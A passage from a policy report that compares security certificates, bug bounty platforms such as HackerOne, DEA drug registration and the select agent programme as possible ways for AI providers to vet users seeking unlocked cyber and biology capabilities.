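Location also affects who can earn the certificates. CREST's examination was available in more than 70 countries at its launch, but candidates must be able to reach a suitable test centre. GIAC cites legal restrictions affecting places including China, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Palestine. OSCP+ candidates don't have to travel to a test centre, but they must write a detailed professional report, and they can fail because of it even if they broke into enough machines. The report is probably hardest for people who aren't fluent in English.

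People who do security work only occasionally are also unlikely to have a certificate. The administrator with the mail server could earn the CREST certificate, but few people would pay £875 and pass two examinations to check one machine.

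## Bug bounty platforms

A freelancer who can't afford a certificate can still build a reputation on a bug bounty platform. On sites such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, a researcher reports a flaw in a company's system, and the company pays a bounty if the flaw is real and serious enough. These sites also host vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but often pay nothing.

### How a platform comes to know a researcher

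HackerOne scores researchers on their reports. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points. Researchers gain 7 points when a company accepts their report, lose 5 when it rejects the report as "not applicable", and lose 10 for spam. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with what that company usually pays. HackerOne makes researchers with high totals eligible for private programmes and limits how many reports those with low totals can submit.

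A researcher can also reach a high total by submitting many mediocre reports, so HackerOne calculates two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average per bounty, from 0 to 50. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, so a company can expect a larger share of Alice's reports to be valid. If companies accepted some of a researcher's reports and rejected the rest as not applicable, a Signal of 4 would mean they had accepted three quarters (0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 5 = 4).

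In 2026 HackerOne and Bugcrowd began requiring researchers to prove their identity before submitting reports to most paid programmes. Under HackerOne's *ID Verification*, researchers must renew the check every year or lose the right to submit, and anyone who uses false documents or a stand-in is permanently banned. Bugcrowd intends to check each researcher only once. HackerOne's yearly renewal would suit an AI provider better because it limits the age of the identity evidence. HackerOne also lets each person verify only one profile, which makes it harder for a banned researcher to return under another name.

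HackerOne runs Clear, a group of researchers who have passed a criminal records check, for companies that want to know more about people before letting them test sensitive systems. HackerOne's *Background Checks* sets the minimum for an invitation at a Signal of 4, an Impact of 15 and $15,000 in lifetime bounties. An outside company, Checkr, then runs the check, which covers the past seven years, and repeats it regularly. Clear researchers also accept stricter rules on confidentiality and conduct, and some programmes verify their citizenship or right of residence.

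Synack, a rival platform, vets researchers before their first job. It reviews each applicant's CV, tests their technical skill, checks their identity and background, interviews them about their behaviour, and trains them. In *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*, the company says it has more than 1,500 researchers and has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. That rate doesn't show how honest the successful applicants are, because Synack may have rejected most of the others for lack of skill. Synack's monitoring provides more useful evidence of their honesty, because their test traffic passes through the company's own network, which records it and lets the company stop a test immediately.

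Synack also relies on credentials issued by other organizations. It offers a special admission route to people whose GIAC certificates it can verify digitally.

### What a record adds to an examination

A bounty record is some evidence of a researcher's past conduct as well as skill. Unlike a day-long examination on a simulated network, it can cover years of work on real systems, under rules the researcher accepted in writing and for companies that can complain.

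However, HackerOne's points measure how useful the reports are. A researcher who secretly kept a copy of customers' data and then reported the flaw would earn the same 7 points as an honest one. A provider would need to ask separately whether the platform had ever disciplined the researcher. The provider would also learn little about what the researcher does elsewhere. The BlackCat insiders could have had excellent bounty records while attacking companies that had never invited them to test their systems.

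### Programme scope as permission for a job

Each bounty programme has a scope, which lists the systems that researchers may and may not test. HackerOne keeps scope as structured data that other software could read. OpenAI's bounty policy authorises researchers to test within its scope, according to besthub.dev's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. Many policies also include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The disclose.io project maintains a public directory of programmes with their scope and safe-harbour wording (*Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*).

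This is the evidence of authorisation that licences and certificates lack, and a platform could pass it to a provider. Suppose the company with the suspect mail server runs a private bounty programme. On 7 December it adds the server to the scope and invites a researcher, Leila Haddad, to test it until 18 December. Haddad asks an AI provider to unlock exploit writing and agrees to let it contact the platform. The platform could answer the provider's questions like this:

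| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the researcher? | Leila Haddad, whose identity the platform verified on 3 March 2026 |
| Which system may Haddad test? | mail.example.com |
| What may Haddad do? | Prove that a flaw is real, without reading stored mail or overloading the server |
| When does permission end? | 18 December 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| Can it end sooner? | Yes, if the company changes the scope or withdraws the invitation |

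The provider would unlock the model for Haddad and lock it again at the deadline. If the company fixed the server on 11 December and removed it from the scope, the platform would notify the provider, which could end Haddad's access that day. Platforms already hold much of this information, but they would have to send it in a form the provider could authenticate, such as a digitally signed statement.

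An exploit for this mail server would probably also work on every unpatched server running the same software. The platform's answer limits what Haddad has permission to do, but it wouldn't stop the exploit from working on other servers once Haddad had a copy. A provider could enforce the permission much more strictly if the model ran the test itself and could reach only the named address.

The platform would also have to know that the server belongs to the company that listed it. This method works best for private programmes, because a public programme authorises anyone who follows its rules, and a thief could cite its scope as easily as an honest researcher could. The administrator's employer gives the authorisation, and a platform would have no record of it.

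### The HackerOne insider

Platform staff can read about flaws that companies haven't fixed yet. In 2022 a HackerOne employee took information from researchers' reports and anonymously offered it to the affected customers outside the platform, hoping to collect bounties. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June, and HackerOne notified seven customers the employee had or may have contacted, according to The Stack (2022).

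A customer reported a suspicious message to HackerOne on 22 June. HackerOne identified an employee as the likely culprit within 11 hours, cut off their access within 24 and dismissed them on 30 June. A Twitter account that apparently belonged to the employee accused HackerOne of making baseless claims.

HackerOne withdrew access far faster than nursing boards typically do. But the warning came from a customer, after the employee had been reading reports for up to 11 weeks. Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022) quotes HackerOne as saying that its logs made the quick investigation possible, and as promising more staff and better automated detection of unusual access. If platforms began vouching for users of AI models, a dishonest employee might also be able to vouch for an accomplice. A provider should ask who can change a researcher's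 status and whether anyone reviews those changes.

### Whom the platforms leave out

Some researchers can't pass the checks because of where they live. HackerOne refuses identity documents that its verification company doesn't support and makes no exceptions. Clear is closed to people from 15 countries and territories where HackerOne says the law forbids criminal records checks, including Israel, Hong Kong and Iran.

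War and sanctions can also affect researchers with good records. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, HackerOne paused payments to researchers in Russia and Belarus and warned that it might have to hold rewards for those in occupied parts of Ukraine. The Stack reported that Bugcrowd and another platform, Intigriti, also froze payments to researchers in Russia and Belarus. Payments to other Ukrainians were late. HackerOne also sent its 15 Ukrainian Clear researchers a message about extra screening. It later called the message poorly worded, apologised, and said it had not suspended them.

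HackerOne had little choice under sanctions law about some of these payments, but the confusing messages were its own mistake. If an AI provider relied on Clear status, a similar mistake could make a researcher lose access to its model. The provider should ask platforms to distinguish researchers who broke the rules from those whose payments or paperwork are on hold.

Newcomers have no Signal because HackerOne calculates it only after more than three closed reports, yet some programmes now require a minimum score. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, requires a Signal of at least 1.0. A researcher would score 1.0 if half of their reports were valid and the rest were "not applicable". Since 19 February 2026, researchers without a Signal have had to contact the project another way, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

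Newcomers can start with less demanding programmes. Experienced testers who have always worked inside companies may also lack a bounty record, but it would make little sense for a provider to treat them as beginners.

### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Node.js introduced its minimum because of a surge in poor reports. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, has described a similar problem in posts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, including *The pressure* and *curl security moves again* (2026).

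curl's bounty worked well at first. From 2019 it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000. Then the team began to receive many reports that described non-existent flaws, often written with AI. The share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had been above 15% in earlier years and fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg wrote that HackerOne's reputation system and settings had not been enough to keep the bad reports out. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It found GitHub's tools unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

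The number of reports fell sharply after the bounty ended, although Stenberg thought the move to GitHub might be part of the reason. But from around March, reports arrived at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and their quality was higher than ever. Stenberg was soon spending almost every working day on them.

curl's experience in 2025 was not typical of HackerOne as a whole. HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions across the platform had grown 76% in a year, while the share it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. Even so, long queues have made other companies change their rules. GitHub (2026) restructured its own bounty programme in July, and Bugcrowd now bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports. Bugcrowd had found people using several accounts to get around its penalties, and some apparently using its verdicts on their reports to train AI systems.

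These abuses are a good argument for identity checks, because points mean little if a researcher can abandon a bad record and open a new account. But an identity check can't show whether the account holder, someone else, or an AI wrote the reports.

### What reputation measures when an AI agent leads the ranking

XBOW, a company that builds an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, took first place in HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. In August, it announced that it had reached first place worldwide (XBOW, 2025). HackerOne responded to complaints by ranking companies separately from individuals. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it, but that many individual hackers also use AI.

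Separate rankings therefore don't show how much of an individual's record is their own work. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 85% of researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey said they were actively building their AI skills. A high score now measures what a person and their tools achieved together. Those tools can be powerful even without unlocked access. In October 2026, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that XBOW took six days to combine three flaws in Chrome into a working attack on Windows. Google has since fixed all three.

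This could make a provider's vetting circular, because a user could earn a high score with the provider's public model and then cite that score to get access to a stronger model. The score would be weaker evidence of the user's unaided skill than before. It would still be some evidence of their conduct, because the user chose the targets and was responsible for what the agent submitted.

The kinds of flaws a researcher has found may also matter. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz that AI is less reliable at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. A record with many such findings is probably better evidence of human skill than a long list of routine ones. But HackerOne has a commercial interest in saying that human researchers remain valuable, and Sprague would not predict how long their advantage would last.

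### HackerOne's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

HackerOne joined Project Glasswing in July 2026 and uses Claude Mythos 5 to secure its own infrastructure and products. HackerOne (2026) says that it does not apply the model to customers' programmes, and names Anthropic as one of its customers. In September, HackerOne made OpenAI's cyber models available in three of its products, which help customers find and repair flaws. Customers choose whether to turn the models on.

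HackerOne would not be a fully independent certifier, because it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for models it uses or sells, and Anthropic pays it for services. Bugcrowd also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, whose bug bounty it manages.

The ties to providers may be the smaller problem, because a provider suffers if the certifier approves dangerous people and so has reason to want careful checks. HackerOne's interest in its own researchers is more worrying, because better models could help them find more flaws and make its platform more attractive. HackerOne also sells automated penetration testing, so it could gain by being slow to certify people who work for a competitor such as XBOW. An outside auditor could check for both biases by reviewing a sample of approvals and refusals. Rejected researchers would also need a way to appeal to someone other than HackerOne.

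No platform appears to certify its researchers to an AI provider yet. HackerOne's agreements cover its own systems and products, and neither announcement offers unlocked access to the people who submit reports. In January 2026, HackerOne proposed a framework to legally protect people who study flaws in AI systems, as CyberScoop reported, but permission to test a model is different from permission to use its blocked capabilities.

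A company can cite the bounties it pays when its red team applies to Anthropic, but the researchers who earn them have to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI themselves. Neither company's published criteria mention a platform score.

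## Registration for controlled drugs and dangerous pathogens

While bug bounty platforms judge researchers by their past work, governments keep lists of who may handle dangerous drugs and pathogens, and try to track the drugs and pathogens themselves. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the people and businesses that handle controlled drugs such as opioids, and the Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

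### From the state licence to the pharmacy counter

To prescribe oxycodone, a strong opioid, a US doctor must first get a state licence to practise and prescribe, and then register with the DEA. US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and a registration covers particular ones. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, which doctors can't ordinarily prescribe. Schedules II to V are ordered from the drugs most open to abuse to those least open to it. Registration also applies to a place, so a doctor who prescribes in two states normally needs a registration for each.

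Registrants who keep stocks of drugs must record all drugs coming in and going out, count their stock at least every two years, and report thefts. The DEA can inspect their premises and compare the stock with the records. A doctor who only writes prescriptions has no stock to count, so the evidence of what they prescribed is mostly in the pharmacy's files.

The pharmacist makes the last check. Under DEA regulations, a prescription is valid only if it serves a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist and prescriber share responsibility for ensuring that it does. A pharmacist who sees one clinic prescribe the same large dose of oxycodone to every patient should ask why. Knowingly filling a prescription that has no medical purpose is illegal.

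A doctor's registration to prescribe controlled drugs doesn't determine whether a particular patient gets one. An AI provider could handle unlocked access the same way, using a credential to decide who may make requests and a separate check to decide whether to answer each one.

### How closely the DEA watches registrants

The DEA has more than 2.2 million registrants, according to the DEA's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, and the number grows by about 3% a year. Over 1.9 million are medical practitioners. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) describes how the agency checks them.

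For a new application, a specialist confirms the address, looks up the state licence on the board's website, and searches the DEA's records for earlier disciplinary action. The specialist also makes background inquiries in one DEA database and two commercial ones, and should refer anything damaging to an investigator. A practitioner pays $888 for a registration that lasts three years.

Renewals get much less attention. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the DEA received over 2.1 million new and renewal applications, and its computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without anyone reviewing them. The auditors concluded that the agency was relying on the "good faith and veracity" of people renewing. The DEA could not find any risk assessment done before it introduced automatic approval.

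The auditors then checked 300 registered practitioners, 30 from each of ten states. Three had an expired state licence. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state records, and the DEA had referred only two of them for further review. The sample wasn't random, so the results can't be generalized to all registrants. In 2016, GAO had flagged 864 of 1.4 million registrants as possibly ineligible or a higher risk, for example because they were in prison or recorded as dead. That count doesn't measure how many registrants misused their registration.

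Most doctors are never inspected after they register. The DEA carried out 1,827 scheduled investigations in fiscal year 2025, but the work plan the auditors examined set no target number of investigations for medical practitioners because the agency lacked the staff. It had fewer than 700 investigators for 1.9 million practitioners. Investigations of practitioners generally start with a complaint or a tip, as they do at nursing boards.

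The DEA began 176 administrative actions against registrants in fiscal year 2025, a number it calls a record. In 135 cases it ordered the registrant to show why they should keep the registration, and in 41 it suspended the registration immediately. Registrants can contest these actions, so the total is not a count of revoked registrations. The rate is about 8 actions per 100,000 registrants, but with so few investigators, that low rate is poor evidence that the other registrants are following the rules.

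In November 2025, the DEA announced a conviction over a $100 million scheme at Done Health, an online health company, to distribute the stimulant Adderall illegally. Better identity checks would not have stopped it, because schemes like this depend on clinicians with genuine prescribing rights. Theft of prescribers' credentials is harder to assess because federal agencies don't appear to publish how often it happens.

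A provider that accepted DEA registration should also check the state licence, because the auditors found people who were still registered with the DEA after losing it. Checking the DEA register looks feasible. PolicyRisk's *DEA Revises Form for Drug Data Access Requests* describes a database in which outside businesses can look up registrants' names and status, for instance before hiring a practitioner. It is unclear whether the DEA would give an AI company access for this purpose.

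### Signing a controlled prescription electronically

The DEA has allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs since 2010. Its rules keep the doctor's identity separate from the doctor's permission to prescribe.

An outside body that meets federal standards verifies a doctor's identity and then issues a credential with two factors. The factors must be two different kinds from among a password, a physical feature such as a fingerprint, and a device separate from the computer. Hospitals may instead verify the identity of their own doctors.

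Before the doctor can prescribe with the credential, two people in an ordinary practice must confirm that the doctor's state authority and DEA registration are current, then turn on permission to prescribe in the software. At least one of the two must be a registrant who already has a two-factor credential. This makes it harder for a dishonest receptionist to give prescribing access to someone who shouldn't have it.

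The doctor then uses both factors to sign prescriptions, one patient at a time. A doctor who loses the device must report it within one business day of discovering the loss. The practice must remove the permission on the day it learns that the device is missing, the registration has lapsed or the doctor has left.

Each step has a counterpart in unlocked model access:

| Step | Electronic prescribing | Unlocked model |
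|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | An approved outside body, or the doctor's hospital | An identity company such as Persona, or the user's employer |
| Prove permission | State authority and DEA registration | A credential for the type of work, and the system owner's consent |
| Turn on access | Two people, at least one of them a registrant | An administrator and a second approved user |
| Make a request | The doctor signs with both factors | The user confirms a high-risk job with a security key |
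| Question the request | The pharmacist | The provider's classifiers and reviewers |
| Withdraw access | The practice, on the day it learns of a problem | The employer or provider, equally fast |

OpenAI already does much of this, since it uses an outside identity company and requires individuals to register a hardware key. But OpenAI uses the key to protect the sign-in, while a doctor uses the device to sign the prescription itself. A thief who took over an approved user's open session with a model might therefore be able to ask for an exploit, whereas one who took over a doctor's session could not sign for oxycodone without the second factor.

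Asking for the key at every prompt would be impractical, because a user may send hundreds of prompts a day and an AI agent may work unattended for hours. It would make more sense to require one signature per job. The administrator with the mail server could use the key to approve testing of only that machine until Friday, much as a prescription names a patient, a drug and a quantity. The signature would leave a record linking the person to the target, which an investigator could use later.

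Hospitals also have a good answer to the problem of many users under one approval. Trainee doctors can prescribe under the hospital's DEA registration if the hospital gives each of them an individual code, added after the hospital's number. A pharmacist can call the hospital to check the code. An AI provider could require a company with 75 seats to do the same. The provider would then know which employee made a request, even though it had never vetted that employee.

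The proof of permission is the hardest part to copy. The United States has one national register of prescribers, backed by state boards. Security testing has no equivalent, so an AI provider would have to combine a certificate, an employer's confirmation and a client's consent.

### The buprenorphine waiver

The US Congress abolished a credential, creating something close to an experiment on how many legitimate users it had kept out. That number is usually hard to determine.

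Buprenorphine is an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to other opioids. Under a law passed in 2000, a doctor who wanted to prescribe it for addiction needed an X-waiver as well as DEA registration. The same doctor could prescribe oxycodone for pain without the waiver. According to *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, doctors had to take eight hours of training, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who became eligible in 2016, had to take 24. The waiver also capped the number of patients at 30 in the first year and, for most of its history, 100 after that. In 2016 the upper limit rose to 275.

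In April 2021, the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians with no more than 30 patients. Congress abolished the waiver in December 2022.

Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied what happened next using a national prescription database. It covered 92% of filled prescriptions, according to the Dayton Daily News. HMP Global Learning Network's *One Year After X Waiver Axing, Few New Patients Prescribed Meds* explains that they used an interrupted time series, which measures the trend before a change and then looks for a jump or a bend afterwards. At the end of 2023 there were 53,600 prescribers, 27% more than a year earlier, while the number of patients had risen by only about 2%, to around 845,000.

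These figures imply that the average prescriber had about 20% fewer patients than before (1.02 ÷ 1.27 = 0.80). This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) summarises another time-series study that also found more prescribers but fewer patients per prescriber. Most of the new prescribers apparently treated only a few patients, or took over patients that others would have treated.

Longer and more local studies had similar results. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) reports that the number of prescribers grew steadily from May 2021 to December 2024, especially among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The number of patients grew until the waiver ended, then levelled off and even dipped in the following months. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* detected no change in that state's prescriptions.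 Its estimate of the immediate effect ranged from about 4,100 fewer prescriptions a month to about 1,800 more, so the study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The partial loosening in 2021 had even less effect. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined 33 communities in four states with severe opioid problems. The number of clinicians with a waiver grew faster in three of the four states, but many did not use it, and in general neither the number who prescribed nor the number of patients rose.

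So the waiver kept thousands of clinicians from prescribing, but removing it helped few additional patients in the first year or two. Chua and other experts blamed obstacles including the drug's price, insurance rules, pharmacies that didn't stock it, and doctors who thought these patients took up too much time. Some patients were also reluctant because buprenorphine can trigger withdrawal symptoms, especially in people who have been using fentanyl.

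This result should be treated with caution, partly because the waiver ended everywhere at once, so there was no group of states for comparison. States were also reviewing who qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance that pays for much of this treatment, and the resulting loss of coverage may have hidden a benefit from the new rules. The R Street Institute's *Impact of Decriminalizing Buprenorphine Diversion* (2026) notes that, since 2020, telehealth rules had already let clinicians with waivers start patients on the drug without seeing them in person. After two decades of the waiver requirement, the doctors keenest to treat addiction already had a waiver and the rest had built practices that didn't need one, so abolishing the requirement may not show what would have happened if it had never existed.

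An AI provider's approved users are like the clinicians, and the people whose systems those users protect are like the patients. If a provider stopped requiring a certificate, it might gain many more users but see few additional flaws repaired, because companies would still lack the staff to install the fixes. The provider should measure both approved users and repaired flaws, since counting only approved clinicians would have made the end of the waiver look like a great success.

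None of these studies measured whether the waiver had prevented misuse, so they don't show that it was worthless. Congress replaced it with a broader one-time requirement. Since June 2023, nearly every practitioner who registers with the DEA has had to complete eight hours of training on addiction. Applicants tick a box to confirm that they have done the training, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA asks for no proof unless it opens an investigation. An AI provider should not treat the registration as evidence that its holder completed the training.

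### Who may work with dangerous pathogens

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls a list of "select agents" that includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin. An institution first registers, listing the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only the work it describes.

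Each person also needs approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the steps. An official at the institution submits the person's details, and the government assigns an identifying number. The person fills in an FBI form, the official reviews and signs it, and the institution sends it to the FBI with the person's fingerprints. The FBI searches electronic records to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person", and the programme grants or refuses access on that basis. Approval lasts three years.

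The law defines restricted persons by fixed categories. These include people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, and people in the country illegally. They also include people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and most nationals of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. An applicant can be restricted without having done anything suspicious, and the FBI does not weigh the merits of the research against the restriction.

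Fixed categories are quick to apply and leave little room for favouritism, but they miss a great deal. A troubled person with no court record can pass, and Bruce Ivins still had access to anthrax more than four years after the programme began. Institutions that hold the most dangerous agents must now also assess each person's suitability, both before granting access and for as long as it lasts. In 2024 this requirement applied to 119 of the 230 registered institutions.

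The latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures for 2024:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People with current approval | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Refusals overturned on appeal | 0 of 4 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Thefts | 0 |
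| Losses | 9 |
| Releases | 273 |

Seven of the 18 people refused were in the country illegally, and six had serious convictions. Refusals had ranged from 10 to 30 a year since 2015. The small number doesn't show how many dangerous people the check keeps out. Anyone who knows they will fail has little reason to apply, and an institution is unlikely to put forward an employee with an obvious problem.

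In these figures, a release means that a worker may have been exposed or that an agent escaped its primary containment, for example through a needle injury or a spill. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention as a precaution. These are often clinical laboratories that test a patient's sample and only later discover what was in it. Registration does not cover people who come across a select agent by accident. Similarly, giving credentialed users unlocked access would not prevent an ordinary model from giving dangerous information to an ordinary user.

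In 2017, GAO found safety flaws at the programme's approved laboratories and a lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*. The two agencies in charge have their own laboratories, so the government is partly inspecting itself.

### Effects on research

The register has shrunk since 2015, with declines in most years. The programme oversaw 276 laboratories at the time of GAO's 2017 review. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the materials, though an institution could also decide that because the paperwork has become too much trouble.

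New applicants can wait a long time. Of the 15 applications that the Federal Select Agent Program reviewed in 2024, 12 were from earlier years, and it approved one that dated from 2019. Applicants may cause some of the delay, since they must have a compliant laboratory ready before they can pass inspection. Existing laboratories get answers faster. In 2025, the program issued 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days.

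The best-known attempt to measure the effect on science is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules tightened in 2002, and compared them with papers on a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Research on both agents grew and new authors kept entering the field, but authors left faster than in the comparison group, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding.

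The rules were probably not the only reason for the higher cost. Funding for biodefence soared after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in funding tends to produce fewer papers per dollar. The study makes it unlikely that registration stopped this research. More plausibly, registration made the work slower and more expensive, which a large government laboratory can absorb more easily than a small university can.

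### What happens when nobody can count the answers

Both registers depend heavily on counting. The DEA sets a yearly limit on how much of each Schedule I and II drug American companies may produce, and divides the supply through more than 3,600 individual quotas. Laboratories must account for their select agents and get approval before sending any to another institution. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 resulted from record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a sample without updating the inventory. A system that detects such errors would have a good chance of detecting a theft.

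Copying a model's answer doesn't create a shortage that a stock count could detect. An approved user can send an exploit to a friend and still have it, and the provider's records will look the same as if the user had never shared it.

A provider can still limit the number of requests, which would stop one account from producing exploits for thousands of different systems. But quotas work better for pills, because a dealer needs a steady supply. One exploit can be reused until the software's owners fix the flaw, and an explanation of one difficult laboratory step may be all that someone was missing.

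Withdrawing access also achieves less for AI than for pathogens. A laboratory that leaves the select agent programme must prove that it destroyed its samples or transferred them to another registered laboratory. An AI provider can close an account in seconds, but it can't get back the answers the user has already saved. The harm from a false approval may therefore be done before anyone has a reason to revoke the approval, so the provider has to put more of its effort into checking users before it approves them.

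A provider can monitor use more closely than either agency. The DEA doesn't observe doctors' appointments with patients, and select agent inspectors visit a typical laboratory only occasionally. A provider can watch every request, so it can control the activity even though it can't control the copies.

The select agent rules require separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug used against it, even in a registered laboratory. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. An AI provider could likewise keep a short list of tasks that no approval covers in advance, and have a specialist review each request. Reviews can be thorough when there are so few requests, but users of a popular model would make far more unless the list was very narrow.

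The registers would also leave out most of the people who might need unlocked access. A DEA registration is no reason to help a doctor with virology. Approval to handle select agents is much more relevant, but fewer than 9,000 people have it. A biologist who designs vaccines on a computer may never handle a live sample, and so would have nothing to register. Federal law also restricts what the government may disclose about registered laboratories, so a provider would have to ask a person's institution to confirm that they were approved.

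## Research institutions that vouch for biologists

A biologist's employer usually has much more information about them than any government register contains. Most practising biologists hold no licence, and many never handle a registered pathogen. But the university or company that hired them has a record of their qualifications, knows what they are working on and can discipline them. Many research institutions also have a biosafety committee, which reviews plans for laboratory work with hazardous organisms. Vanderbilt University's committee endorsed the policy in the university's *High Risk Agent Safeguarding* (2025), which even covers how researchers acquire non-viable samples of high-risk agents.

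The limits of screening software are another reason to rely on institutions. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that software cannot reliably determine whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. Comparing it with known pathogens misses dangerous proteins that don't resemble them, and nobody can yet predict toxicity well from a sequence alone. They conclude that a provider should ask whether it trusts the user.

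A biosafety committee mostly considers whether an experiment is safe, and it may never review research done entirely on a computer. A provider that relies on an institution to vouch for a biologist is therefore relying mainly on the institution's hiring, its supervision and its wish to keep its access.

### The "Know Your Scientist" design

Feldman and colleagues borrowed their design from banking. "Know Your Customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and refuse people under sanctions, and banks must also watch for suspicious transactions. In the biological version, institutions vouch for biologists and the provider carries out two kinds of monitoring.

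A researcher applies through their institution instead of directly to the provider. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role and judges whether the proposed use is legitimate. It also checks that the researcher is not on a government exclusion list, such as the US Treasury's sanctions list. People convicted under biological weapons laws would also be ineligible.

The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts to vouch for biologists, and holds them to stricter requirements for riskier models. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, does federally funded research under existing oversight rules, and has followed those rules in the past. The provider might require little of this for a small protein model, but limit access to a model that can design whole genomes to institutions with proven oversight.

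Once the researcher has access, the provider screens the model's outputs. If a design resembles part of a pathogen, the provider can withhold it until a person has compared it with the researcher's stated purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to produce sequences that look like viral proteins, but someone who said they were studying mitochondria would need to explain them. Feldman and colleagues consider this kind of software too unreliable to decide what is dangerous, but here it only has to prompt a review.

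The provider also looks for longer-term patterns, such as repeated flags or use that doesn't fit the declared project. A person must review the case before the provider suspends anyone.

An institution can sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers, if it vets them and takes responsibility for overseeing them. If it repeatedly vouches for people who cause problems, or ignores misconduct, everyone at the institution can lose access. Providers would also share a list of banned users and institutions so that a banned user could not move to another provider.

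Sponsorship comes much closer to delegating the access decision than any provider's current programme does. The provider decides which institutions to trust with which model, and the institution decides who gets access. This goes further than the rules for Anthropic's corporate administrators, because the institution can admit people who don't work for it.

### How existing rules delegate oversight

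Feldman and colleagues point out that the US government already relies on institutions to control access to sensitive research. Their two main examples are export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and the register of dangerous pathogens.

| | Who sets the rules | Who checks the individual | What a careless institution risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | The government | The FBI and the institution | Its registration |
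| Export controls | The government | The institution, using government lists | Legal penalties |
| Know Your Scientist | The provider | The institution, using government lists | Access to the model, possibly at every provider |

The pathogen programme supports the proposed design less than it seems to, because it includes an FBI check and government inspections, and a university vouching for a model user would face neither. Export controls are a closer match, since universities do the daily screening themselves, but one difference is that breaking export rules is illegal.

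Feldman and colleagues suggest two ways the government could get involved. Research funders could require universities to vet users as a condition of grants, probably without new legislation. For the riskiest models, a federal agency could vet individual researchers, although this would need money and permanent staff. Providers could start without either measure, which is the design's main practical advantage.

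The threat to cut off a whole institution is hard to apply fairly. Suppose one user in a thousand misuses a model each year. A university with 2,000 users would have about two cases a year, while a company with 20 would have about a 2% chance of having any. If the provider banned institutions after three cases, it would eventually ban nearly every large university, however careful, and almost no small companies. Counting cases per user would be unfair to small companies, because a single case would give the company a rate of 5%, 50 times the university's. A better test would be whether the institution skipped a check or ignored a warning. Even then, a provider might hesitate to cut off 2,000 people over one administrator's carelessness.

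Shared exclusion lists have a similar weakness. They would stop a banned user from trying one provider after another, but they would also spread one provider's mistake to all the others. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review deadlines to whoever adopts the design. I would include appeals in any shared list. If providers had acted on the FBI's early suspicions about the anthrax letters, Steven Hatfill, who was later cleared, could have lost access everywhere at once.

 

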